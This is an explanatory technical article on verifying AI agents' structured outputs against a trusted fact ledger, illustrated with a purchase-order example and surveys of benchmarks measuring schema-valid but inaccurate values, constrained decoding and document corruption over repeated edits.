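# Checking an AI agent's output against a trusted fact ledger

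## Structured output, schemas and fact ledgers

An AI agent is software in which a generative model, usually a large language model, acts by operating other programs. Checking an agent's output against a fact ledger means comparing the values in that output (names, amounts, settings) with a record of facts that an organisation trusts and the agent cannot alter. This supplements schema validation, which checks automatically that the output has the required fields and that their values have the right types and fall within permitted ranges, because an output can pass schema validation and still contain the wrong amount.

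### Agents and the objects they return

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as having at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools and a choice of actions. The notice covers only agents whose actions make persistent changes outside the agent. A chatbot can misquote a price, but an agent with access to a purchasing database can also write the wrong price into an order, where it stays until someone notices. NIST adds that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight.

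The model produces text and ordinary code acts on it, so the model does not operate the database directly. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs its own code with those arguments and sends the result back. The model then writes a final answer or calls another tool. The guide's standard example is a weather lookup, where a wrong argument does little harm, but its list of possible uses also includes issuing refunds for lost orders, where a wrong argument can lead to a wrong payment.

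Code cannot act reliably on a free-form paragraph, so the arguments usually arrive as a structured object in JSON. *What is a schema?*, an introduction from the project behind the JSON Schema language, describes JSON as a simple format for exchanging data. Its building blocks are objects (sets of labelled fields), arrays (lists), numbers, strings of text, true-or-false values and null. The same order could be written in JSON in many ways, with the amount as a number or as text, and the address in one field or four. A schema, itself written in JSON, specifies which fields an object should have and what kind of value each may hold. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of a protocol for connecting models to outside tools, requires every tool definition to include an input schema and allows a second schema for the tool's results.

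### Order 1187

Suppose a company has an order, number 1187, with a supplier of pumps. The stored order names Hartmann Pumpen GmbH as the supplier and 12,480.00 euros as the amount, with automatic renewal off and delivery to Lindenweg 4 in Kassel. The company's warehouse moves. An employee asks an agent to change the delivery address to Hafenweg 18 and to change nothing else. The agent returns this object, which the purchasing software will save in place of the old order:

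```json
{
  "order_id": 1187,
  "supplier": "Hartman Pumpen GmbH",
  "delivery_address": "Hafenweg 18, 34125 Kassel",
  "amount_eur": 12840.00,
  "auto_renewal": true
}
```

The address is right. But the supplier's name has lost an "n", two digits of the amount have changed places (a difference of 360 euros), and automatic renewal is on. Before saving the object, the software tests it against this schema:

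```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
    "supplier": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "delivery_address": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "amount_eur": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50000 },
    "auto_renewal": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "supplier", "delivery_address",
               "amount_eur", "auto_renewal"],
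  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The object passes the schema. The order number is a whole number, the supplier and address are non-empty text, the amount of 12,840.00 is between 0 and 50,000, and the renewal setting is either true or false. All five fields are present, and no others. The stored order passes for the same reasons, and so would an order with a different supplier and price. Schemas can express much tighter rules than these, but a rule about which amounts are allowed is not a record of this order's amount.

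The three errors are *silent changes*, meaning values that differ from the trusted ones although nobody requested a change and the agent reported none. The new address is not a silent change, because the employee asked for it. If the agent had added a note that it had switched renewal on, that change would not be silent either. It would still be unrequested and perhaps harmful, but somebody could read the note and object. A silent change can also replace a wrong trusted value with a correct one. If the supplier spells its name with one "n" and the purchasing department got it wrong years ago, the agent's spelling still counts as a silent change.

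The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the application should show the user a tool's inputs before making the call. But an employee who sees 12,840.00 in a confirmation window, without the stored 12,480.00 beside it, has to remember the correct amount to catch the error.

The other, stronger precaution is to avoid making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, as OpenAI advises developers. In the guide's example, a refund function takes no order number from the model because the application's code supplies it. For order 1187, the tool would accept only an address, and the name, the amount and the renewal setting would never pass through the model. Where a developer can do this, it is probably the first thing to try. It won't cover every case, because some software accepts only whole records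 and some tasks legitimately involve many fields at once. The model also sometimes has to carry a value from one step to the next. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification, a server creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model must repeat in each later call. A narrow tool also doesn't confirm that the address itself is correct.

### Systems of record, slots and entries

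To find the three changes, a program needs a source for the correct values. Organisations usually call the place where they keep these values the system of record. *System of Record*, a glossary entry from the industry standards consortium The Open Group, defines it as a system that "contains and/or controls authoritative source data". For order 1187 this would be the purchasing database, though in some organisations a document such as the signed contract has the same standing.

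According to Dartmouth's data-governance page *Source Systems*, an organisation decides which of its sources are authoritative. An accounting system can be authoritative, for example, but a data warehouse cannot, because it collects data from other systems for reporting. On this account, a source is also authoritative for particular pieces of data. The purchasing database might be the authority for the amount of order 1187, and the company's register of suppliers for the supplier's name.

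In the simplest case, the purchasing database is enough for the check, provided the comparison happens before the agent's output is saved. After the save, the database contains the agent's own values, so comparing the output with the database finds perfect agreement. An agent with permission to write to the record can therefore corrupt the data that should expose its errors. Also, a database that overwrites old values cannot supply the value that was correct last month.

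A *fact ledger* is a trusted record of facts, kept outside the agent's control, that stores each value with its source and the period in which it held. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a record, built to give coding agents a memory that stays correct between sessions. Its data structure and two of its terms also apply to checking outputs. A *slot* is one property of one thing, such as the payment amount of order 1187. An *entry* is one value that a slot has held, with its source and its start and end times.

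Their worked example follows a single slot, the database that a payments service runs on. On day 1 a user states that it is PostgreSQL 14. On day 9 a migration log shows PostgreSQL 16, so the ledger ends the first entry, adds a second and keeps both. On day 10, a question about the current database gets the answer PostgreSQL 16, while a question about day 6 gets PostgreSQL 14. The *as-of time* is the moment a question is about. An entry with start time *s* and end time *e* applies at as-of time *t* when *s* ≤ *t* < *e*. The interval excludes its end so that only the new entry applies at the moment of a change. A current entry has no end time.

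Once the company has recorded the warehouse move, say on 14 September, five entries cover the order:

| Slot (order 1187) | Value | Source | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supplier | Hartmann Pumpen GmbH | supplier register | 2 March | none |
| amount | 12,480.00 euros | signed order | 2 March | none |
| automatic renewal | off | signed order | 2 March | none |
| delivery address | Lindenweg 4, 34117 Kassel | signed order | 2 March | 14 September |
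| delivery address | Hafenweg 18, 34125 Kassel | employee's request | 14 September | none |

For an as-of time of 14 September, the agent's object matches the ledger on the address but not on the other three slots. A June delivery note with the Lindenweg address would also be correct for its own date. These comparisons don't show that the ledger's entries are true. How much trust the ledger deserves depends on how values get into it and which source prevails when two conflict.

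### Validity and accuracy

Checking the object that the agent returned means asking whether it has the right form and whether its values are correct.

Data managers separated these questions well before language models were connected to purchasing systems. *The Government Data Quality Framework* (Government Data Quality Hub, 2020), guidance for UK public bodies, defines validity as "the degree to which the data is in the range and format expected" and accuracy as "the degree to which data matches reality". Schema validation tests validity, so it doesn't catch the three inaccuracies in the agent's version of order 1187, which is valid throughout.

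The framework illustrates the gap with a school that requires new pupils to be five before 31 August. A parent from the United States writes a child's date of birth as 09/08, meaning 8 September. The school reads it as 9 August and admits a child who is too young. Both readings are real dates in an acceptable format, so a format check would not have caught the mistake.

Both the definitions and the school come largely from DAMA UK's *The Six Primary Dimensions for Data Quality Assessment* (2013), a white paper by a working group of data-management professionals. The case for a ledger rests on the paper's point that accuracy, unlike most aspects of data quality, cannot be assessed by analysing the data alone. Someone has to compare the data with the thing it represents or with an authoritative reference data set. The paper gives the example of a business checking its customers' details against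 the official list of voters. In order 1187, inspecting the figure 12,840.00 therefore cannot show that it is wrong. A reviewer who has only the object could at most conclude, correctly, that the amount is plausible. DAMA UK also asks that reference data be "of the same chronology" as the data under test, which is why the ledger stores start and end times with each value.

A ledger is a reference data set in this sense, so comparing an agent's output with it shows whether the two agree. That agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the ledger is correct.

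Schema validation is a safe first filter only if its rules are right. According to DAMA UK, a value must be valid to be accurate, but a badly designed rule can reject a correct value. In another of the white paper's school examples, a class identifier must consist of a teacher's three initials and a two-digit year group. The school then appoints Sally Hearn, who has no middle name. The database rejects SH09, the correct identifier for her class, and the staff consider padding it to SZH09, which would pass but give her an initial she does not have. DAMA UK prefers to change the rule. An agent that retries after a rejection is under similar pressure to supply a value that passes, whether or not it is true.

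JSON Schema's introduction says that a sufficiently complex data format will likely need two phases of validation, structural and semantic, and that the semantic phase will likely need a general-purpose programming language.

Recent tests suggest that language models often produce output that fits a schema but contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the resulting JSON with a verified answer. In one example, the source describes a musician as a "country music artist", but the output says "American country music artist". The schema accepts either description. GPT-5.4 ranked first overall. Its output passed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched exactly (both averages give more weight to complicated schemas). On ordinary text,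 the best of the 21 models matched 83.0% of values exactly. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models extract data from messages, also scores the document's validity separately from the correctness of its values.

Singh and colleagues score strictly, so their figures do not mean that one value in five is false. A model that answers "United States" where the key has "American" scores zero for that value, as do correct items in the wrong order. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, and they work for JigsawStack, a company that sells its own AI services. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark tests extraction, in which a model finds values in a text and puts them into fields. The agent in the order 1187 example already had the correct values in fields and only had to keep them unchanged. That ought to be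 easier, but the benchmark does not measure how often models fail at it.

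## What a schema check proves and what it lets through

A validator is a program that checks the agent's text against a schema. It either accepts the text or lists the rules the text breaks. Acceptance proves that the output is one of the objects the schema allows. For order 1187, those objects include the correct order, the agent's faulty version and a very large number of others.

### From parsing to permitted lists

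The validator first parses a string of characters into an object with fields. A missing bracket ends the process there. If parsing succeeds, the validator checks the fields and their values. The schema for order 1187 sets required fields, types and a range. The purchasing department could add patterns, which describe a text character by character, and lists of all acceptable values.

| Check | Example rule | Rejects | Accepts, although wrong |
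|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | the text is JSON | an object without its closing bracket | the agent's object, with its three errors |
| Required fields | the order names a supplier | an order with no supplier | an order that names another company |
| Types | the amount is a number | "12,480 euros" | 12840.00 |
| Ranges | the amount is between 0 and 50,000 | 124800.00 | 12840.00 |
| Patterns | the address contains a five-digit postcode | Hafenweg 18, Kassel | Hafenweg 81, 34125 Kassel |
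| Permitted lists | payment is due after 14, 30 or 60 days | 45 days | 60 days, where the contract gives 30 |

A parsing error can hide other errors in the same output. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt and validated 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed. In 681 of the failures, the parser could not read the JSON because the model had wrapped it in Markdown code fences. With the fences removed, only 48.0% of those outputs passed. Most of the others broke a length limit that the parsing error had not mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures, while the three GPT-5.6 models failed on between 3.5% and 5.3% of attempts.

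Verma's schema also rejected some faithful values. It required identifiers to start with a letter, so it rejected 888_7th_avenue, which a GPT-5.6 model returned for an entity named after a street address. The study measured only the form of outputs, not whether their content was correct.

### Constrained decoding

A validator checks finished text against the schema, whereas constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is producing the text. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a few digits or a bracket. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and code called the decoder picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder first blocks every token that would make it impossible for the output to satisfy the schema.

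The decoder needs a quick way to determine which tokens to block. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compares two common tools for this. Outlines converts the schema into a finite-state machine, which in effect maps each position in the output to the tokens that may follow it. XGrammar compiles the schema into a grammar and uses it at each step to produce a string of bits that marks every token as allowed or blocked.

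In order 1187, the schema allows only true or false in the "auto_renewal" field, so the model cannot write "yes", but it can still write either value. Once the model has written 12 in the amount field, the schema allows the next digit to be 4, as in 12,480, or 8, as in 12,840.

The arithmetic shows why the guarantee covers form only. Let p(t) be the probability that the model gives to token t, and let A be the set of tokens the schema allows next. The decoder sets the probability of everything outside A to zero and rescales the rest:

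p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A), for every t in A

The decoder divides every allowed token's probability by the same sum, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same. Suppose the model gives the correct digit, 4, a probability of 0.95, gives the wrong digit, 8, a probability of 0.03, and spreads the remaining 0.02 over tokens that the schema blocks. After blocking, 4 has a probability of about 0.969 and 8 about 0.031. Some newer decoders also enforce certain rules about meaning, such as type rules in program code, but *AGDecode* (2026) describes these methods as much more complex and time-consuming.

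Chavan tested both tools on five small open models with 14 tasks. Depending on the model, 78.6% to 100% of outputs were valid without constraints, and all were valid with either tool. Content also improved, most clearly where a model had the right value in the wrong type. On a receipt task, two models had written prices as text ("4.98") instead of numbers, and forcing a number raised their score from zero to full marks. Other errors remained. When a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted a list with a single call. Another model produced the email under constraints, but the body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

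Enforcing a schema does little when a model's output is already valid. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on a standard test of tool calls, the Llama and Mistral models tested produced valid calls every time without enforcement, and that enforcing the schema changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

Enforcing an output structure during decoding can make the values less accurate in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The model got 91.5% of the entries correct when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when the decoder enforced the same structure. Every output was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, including a 30-minute meeting that became 180 minutes. On Ray's other tasks, constraints made another small model, SmolLM2,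 more accurate, so the harm is not general.

Enforcing the schema seems to affect larger models less. When Singh and colleagues enforced it for three commercial models on meeting transcripts, the share of exactly correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Oddly, GPT-5.4 passed the schema less often with enforcement (80.8%) than without it (86.9%). Replies cut off by a length limit before the closing bracket could cause such a drop. Decoding tools also differ in which schema rules they support, as Verma points out, so an application should still validate the finished output.

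### How many amounts the schema accepts

Suppose the company raises the ceiling for orders to 100,000 euros and allows amounts with two decimals. The amount field then accepts every whole number of cents from 0 to 10,000,000, which makes 10,000,001 values. One of them, 12,480.00, is right for order 1187. (With the earlier ceiling of 50,000 euros, the count is 5,000,001.)

The count of allowed values shows how little a pass reveals about the amount. It isn't the chance of an error, because an agent doesn't pick amounts at random. Even a range from 12,000 to 13,000 euros leaves 100,001 values, including both 12,480.00 and 12,840.00. A limit between those two amounts would catch the error, but anyone who could deliberately set it there would already know the right amount. The renewal field has only two possible values, and a schema used for every order must accept both.

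JSON Schema's "const" keyword requires one exact value. A developer could generate a separate schema for order 1187 that accepts only 12,480.00, which would catch the transposed digits. But the developer would have to take that figure from a trusted record, so this amounts to a ledger comparison written as a schema.

### Catalogues, totals and check digits

Short of fixing each value, developers can shrink the accepted set with rules that draw on more information.

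The supplier field in order 1187 accepts any non-empty text. If the software instead checks the field against a permitted list, filled from the company's supplier register at each validation, "Hartman Pumpen GmbH" fails because the register contains no such company. The wrong supplier still passes if it is in the register. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) includes an example of the same limit in constrained decoding, a tool call in which the model chose a value from the permitted list that was not the expected one.

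A list can also cause an error if the decoder enforces it and the right answer is missing. If a supplier has not been registered yet, the model would have to name another company. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) raises this problem for lists of tools, where the answer most likely to be missing is that no tool fits. Adding an option such as "not listed" lets the model indicate that the right answer is missing.

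An order's total can be checked against the sum of its parts. Say the 12,480.00 euros consist of eight pumps at 1,500.00 each and 480.00 for delivery, leaving tax aside. If the agent changes only the total to 12,840.00, the check catches the error. But if the agent also changes the price of a pump to 1,545.00, the eight pumps come to 12,360.00, delivery brings the total to 12,840.00, and the order passes with two wrong values. The check also misses errors in two parts that cancel out. When it does report a problem, it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

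A rule that checks totals can catch errors that break the arithmetic. In a case from *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction from business documents, a typewritten form from Texas lists two volumes of water, 49,412 and 11,510, and their total, 60,922. The model Gemma4 26B left out the second volume and shifted the later numbers by one field, so the total became 11,510 and 60,922 became the quantity of skimmed hydrocarbons. A type check would accept the values it returned because they are all still numbers, but the volumes no longer add up to the total.

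According to Verma, JSON Schema cannot express rules that require fields to agree with each other, and a decoder cannot enforce them, so the application must check them afterwards. Verma's schemas included four such rules, one of which required the stated number of facts to match the number listed. No output that reached these rules broke one. Models may be good at keeping their output consistent, which would limit what consistency rules can catch, but many outputs failed before reaching these rules.

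Check digits protect against slips in a single value. An international bank account number (IBAN) has two, calculated from its other characters. To test the number, software moves its first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (from 10 for A to 35 for Z) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. The German sample number DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 becomes 370400440532013000131489, which leaves a remainder of 1. If 0532 becomes 0523, the remainder is 36 and the software rejects the number.

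The method catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits. Swapping digits a and b changes the long number by 9 × (a − b) × a power of ten. Since 97 is prime and divides none of these factors, the remainder changes. The same reasoning covers any single wrong digit. If amounts had check digits like these, changing 12,480 to 12,840 would fail the check. However, about one in 97 random numbers in the right format still passes, and so does every genuine account number. The check therefore won't catch an agent that copies another supplier's IBAN or the IBAN of an account that Hartmann Pumpen has since closed.

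None of these rules applies to the renewal setting. A company policy might apply, such as one that forbids automatic renewal above 10,000 euros. Without such a policy, both settings are legitimate.

There is little direct evidence on how much added rules improve an agent's output. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports a small side test, with 15 cases per task, that compared results with and without a set of business-rule validators. With the validators on, the average score rose from 0.966 to 0.973 on questions about policy documents and from 0.920 to 0.933 on support requests, and did not change on database queries. The scores were already high, so the rules had little room to help. In the main experiment, which used GPT-4o-mini, the scoring program flagged 642 of 1,194 schema-valid outputs on extraction from synthetic invoices and complaints.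 The flagged outputs are candidates for review, since human checks of them were not complete.

An agent's later steps don't reliably correct a wrong value that has passed validation. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested this by replacing one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but schema-valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, the share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. The models often failed even without the injected error, partly because the prompt did not show them which parameters the tools expected.

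### How often valid output is wrong

Restaurant orders are a convenient test because the right answer can be defined exactly for a short menu. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduces OrderBench, a benchmark with seven menu items and 300 synthetic customer requests. Some requests are simple, while others exclude an ingredient, ask for something not on the menu or conflict with an allergy. Four open models each handled every request twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls.

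An output counted as correct only if it contained the right decision (accept, reject or ask a question) and matched every item, quantity, size, change and dietary restriction. Li also tallied unsafe acceptances, in which the model accepted an order that the restaurant should not carry out.

| Model | Valid: prompt only / enforced | Correct: prompt only / enforced | Unsafe acceptances, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
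| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 100% | 83.0% / 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 100% | 31.3% / 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68.7% / 100% | 31.7% / 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 91.7% / 100% | 0.0% / 2.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma 2-2B is the extreme case. With enforcement, all of its outputs were valid but only 2% were correct. Enforcement did reduce unsafe acceptances by a few points for Gemma and Llama. For GPT-OSS, the difference between the two modes is small enough to be chance. It made the right decision on about 98% of requests in either mode, so most of its errors were in the details of the order.

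Stronger rules could have caught some of the individual failures, but not all. One customer asked for a classic burger with pineapple, and Qwen3 accepted pineapple as an extra, although the menu doesn't offer it. Checking extras against a list drawn from the menu would have caught this. Another customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen3 ordered two with avocado. No rule based on the menu could reject that order, because every item in it is on the menu.

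OrderBench is strict and artificial. An order that omits a default size counts as incorrect, even though a kitchen might prepare the right meal anyway. Li used one prompt and one provider, and the customers had no chance to answer follow-up questions. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often a real ordering system would fail.

The Structured Output Benchmark from Singh and colleagues has many more test cases, with 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned or printed documents and 115 on recorded meetings. The models received everything as text, with the documents already converted and the meetings transcribed by people, so the scores don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio. The highest share of exactly correct values was 83.0% for the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% for the documents and 23.7% for the meetings, and a different model scored highest on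 each.

Length probably explains part of the drop, since the meeting transcripts averaged about 7,400 tokens and the text passages about 900. Scoring also explains part of it, because an output that fails the schema gets zero for all its values, and failures were more common on audio. But in some of the audio errors, a model simply got a fact wrong. One meeting discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

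When software saves a whole object at once, the share of perfect objects matters more than the share of correct values. GPT-5.4's output almost always passed the schema check, but the entire object was correct for 46.9% of records, excluding audio, where almost no output was perfect. On text alone, 99.97% of its outputs passed and 48.6% were perfect.

The authors may have a commercial interest in the ranking, since they use interfaze.ai addresses and a model called Interfaze-Beta came sixth. The lack of extended reasoning may also have lowered some scores. Both benchmarks predate the strongest models of September 2026.

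*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), a later test that includes those models, had 18 systems extract data from 100 synthetic documents totalling 2,622 pages. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61% of the documents without error, and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Their scores for individual values, which penalise both missing and surplus values, were 93.1% and 96.3%. So the leading models get most values right even in long and difficult documents, but they still make at least one error in about four documents out of ten.

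That rate does not carry over to ordinary paperwork. The authors made the documents harder until few or none of their pilot systems could extract them perfectly, and they note that many systems now score above 95% on older benchmarks. They also work for the company behind LlamaExtract, which came third in their ranking. Still, no type or range check would detect the errors caused by the traps they describe. In one document, a later filing replaces an entire earlier table of investments. A system that misses the note about this reports a holding as 181,170 when the current figure is 164,865, and the same oversight can make 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong.

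## How agents alter values they were not asked to change

The agent in the order 1187 example only had to keep the stored values, but an agent that returns the whole order can't leave a field alone, because the model writes all five fields again, token by token. To keep the amount, it has to produce 12480.00 a second time.

Rewriting a record therefore exposes every value in it to error, including those nobody wanted to change. The most extensive evidence on the damage comes from DELEGATE-52, a document-editing benchmark.

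### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens to a document when a user asks a model for a long series of edits and doesn't check each result. Its benchmark has 310 work environments, about six for each of 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and textile patterns. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of editing tasks (usually five to ten) and some related files that the tasks don't require.

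Scoring edits normally requires someone to write a correct version of every edited document. One study avoided this by pairing each edit with another that reverses it. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no record of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger has the same content as the original, so the researchers can compare the two without knowing what the separate files should have looked like.

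Each pair of edits is a round trip and takes two interactions. Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, each starting from the document that the previous one had produced, for a total of 20 interactions. They defined the score after k interactions as

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the content is the same.

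### Measuring similarity

Each domain has a parser, a program that turns a document into structured data. The recipe parser produces a list of ingredients, each with a name, quantity and unit, along with the steps and tips. A second function compares the structured data from the two documents. It ignores the order of the ingredients and treats 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg as equal, but deducts points for 800 g. Comparing the documents character by character would give misleading scores, because changing "200 g" to "0.2 kg" alters several characters but not the recipe, while changing it to "800 g" alters one character and ruins the dish. Ingredients and steps each make up 40% of a recipe's score, and tips the remaining 20%.

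Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so the paper tests whether a general-purpose measure would have done as well. It compares the parser-based scores for 9,851 results with scores from several such measures, including character differences, word overlap and a rating from 0 to 100 by GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rating came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.634. But many of these results were easy to score because much of the document was missing. Among the roughly 4,600 results whose length was within 20% of the original's, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring 0.474 gives 0.22, which is the basis for the paper's statement that general measures captured at most 25% of the variance. The same calculation on the full sample gives about 40%.

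The lower figure is more relevant to silent changes, since an order with two transposed digits is the same length as the correct one. The model judges also tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Some of the disagreement could still come from the parsers, which the authors acknowledge are imperfect.

### What 19 models did to the documents

All 19 models lost content over the 20 interactions. The table gives the average scores for six of them, as percentages.

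| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 models averaged a loss of about 50%. These are losses in a weighted score, so a 25% loss doesn't mean a quarter of all names and amounts were wrong.

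Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. A short trial would have missed that difference, partly because the damage came in sudden drops. A model would often complete a round trip almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more on a later one. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for 80% to 98% of the total loss, depending on the model. At least one such drop occurred in 55.2% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 38.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A few clean edits at the start are therefore weak evidence that later ones will be clean.

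Results also varied by domain. The paper counts a model as ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

To separate missing content from altered content, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the entries in a ledger, for 38 domains where a count made sense. They defined coverage as the share of the original number of elements that came back, up to a maximum of 1. The loss then splits into two parts:

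deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Suppose a ledger starts with 100 entries, comes back with 95 and scores 0.75. Deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.20. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So the stronger models did less damage, but a larger share of it was corruption, which is hard to see. A reader may notice that a document has shrunk, and a required-fields rule catches a missing amount, but neither check catches an altered amount.

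However, corruption is a broad category here. In the labels for individual failures, it includes duplicated text, syntax errors, reordering and skipped reverse edits, as well as invented or miscalculated content.

### From DELEGATE-52 to a purchase order

Many of the benchmark's documents consist largely of names, amounts or settings, so the results are directly relevant to the values a fact ledger would store. But they count silent changes together with mistakes in requested changes. For example, one task is to convert the amounts in the Hack Club ledger into euros. If an amount is wrong after the reverse edit, the model may have miscalculated a conversion rather than altered a figure it should have left alone. The score also doesn't show which of the two edits caused the damage.

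Changing one address in a five-field order is a much easier task. In a separate test of single round trips with GPT-5.2, tasks that reorganised a whole document, for example by splitting and merging it, scored lower than tasks that changed text in place, though the correlations were weak (at most 0.08 in size). Document length had a larger effect. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. An order like number 1187 is perhaps a hundred tokens long, and an agent might edit it only once, so the rate of damage to such orders is probably far lower than the 25% loss. A company that processes thousands of orders could still accumulate many wrong values.

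Conditions could also be worse in a real office than in the benchmark. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which suggests that irrelevant material adds to the damage. After 100 interactions, its score fell below 60%. The simulated users also gave complete instructions every time, but real users often leave things out and correct themselves later, which the authors expect would increase the losses.

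### Tools and newer models

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also tested whether an agent that could replace a single passage would do less damage to the rest of the file. They built a basic harness (the program that runs an agent and gives it tools) that let four GPT models read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four scored lower with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%.

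This is weak evidence against tools in general. The harness had no tool for replacing one passage in a file. Its writing tool required the complete contents, so a model using it still had to regenerate the whole document. A model could have made a precise change with Python, but GPT-4.1 edited by code alone in only 10% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 45%. The experiment also used tasks chosen because a short program could not complete them by itself. It does show that giving a model file access doesn't prevent it from rewriting the whole document.

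The authors work at Microsoft, which published a clarification after the paper attracted attention. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and the harness as unrepresentative of production systems. According to Microsoft, production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools. That is plausible, but the clarification includes no measurements of a production system, and Microsoft sells products of this kind.

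The newest model in the experiment dates from March 2026, and no results for later models seem to have been published. Later models may well do better, since scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which are 16 months apart.

### Copying long lists of values

Every round trip in DELEGATE-52 involves some editing. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested copying with almost no editing in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They gave each model a list of 100, 300 or 500 numbers and asked for Python code that assigned each number to its own variable. A typical number was 56745205.12641613782888039275. In half the runs, the code also had to add the numbers up. The researchers then searched the code for each number as an exact string.

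In one test, 11 openly available models running on local machines had to copy lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers, with 2,200 runs at each length. With 100 numbers, 909 runs contained the complete list. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs did. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, copied all 100 numbers every time, but on average only 73.9% of the 300 and 35.9% of the 500.

Some decline with length is inevitable if copying is even slightly unreliable. If a model copies each value correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, the probability of copying N values without an error is q^N. When q is 0.999, this is 99.5% for the five fields of order 1187, 90% for 100 values and 61% for 500. Haque and colleagues measured scores that fell much faster. They suggest that models lose their place in a long list because they have no explicit counter of the items they have already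 written.

Another possible cause is a limit on output length. The best run with 300 numbers contained 269 of them, and the best run with 500 contained 271. An accumulation of slips would be less likely to produce such similar maximums. The paper describes this explanation as likely but unconfirmed, because the lengths of the outputs were unavailable. Its search also can't distinguish omitted numbers from numbers copied with a wrong digit.

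The experiment deals directly with numerical values but doesn't establish how many were altered. Its models are also weaker than the leading commercial ones. Where its results carry over, the danger is that incomplete or inaccurate code can still run and produce a sum, and a reader can't tell from the sum that 30 numbers are missing.

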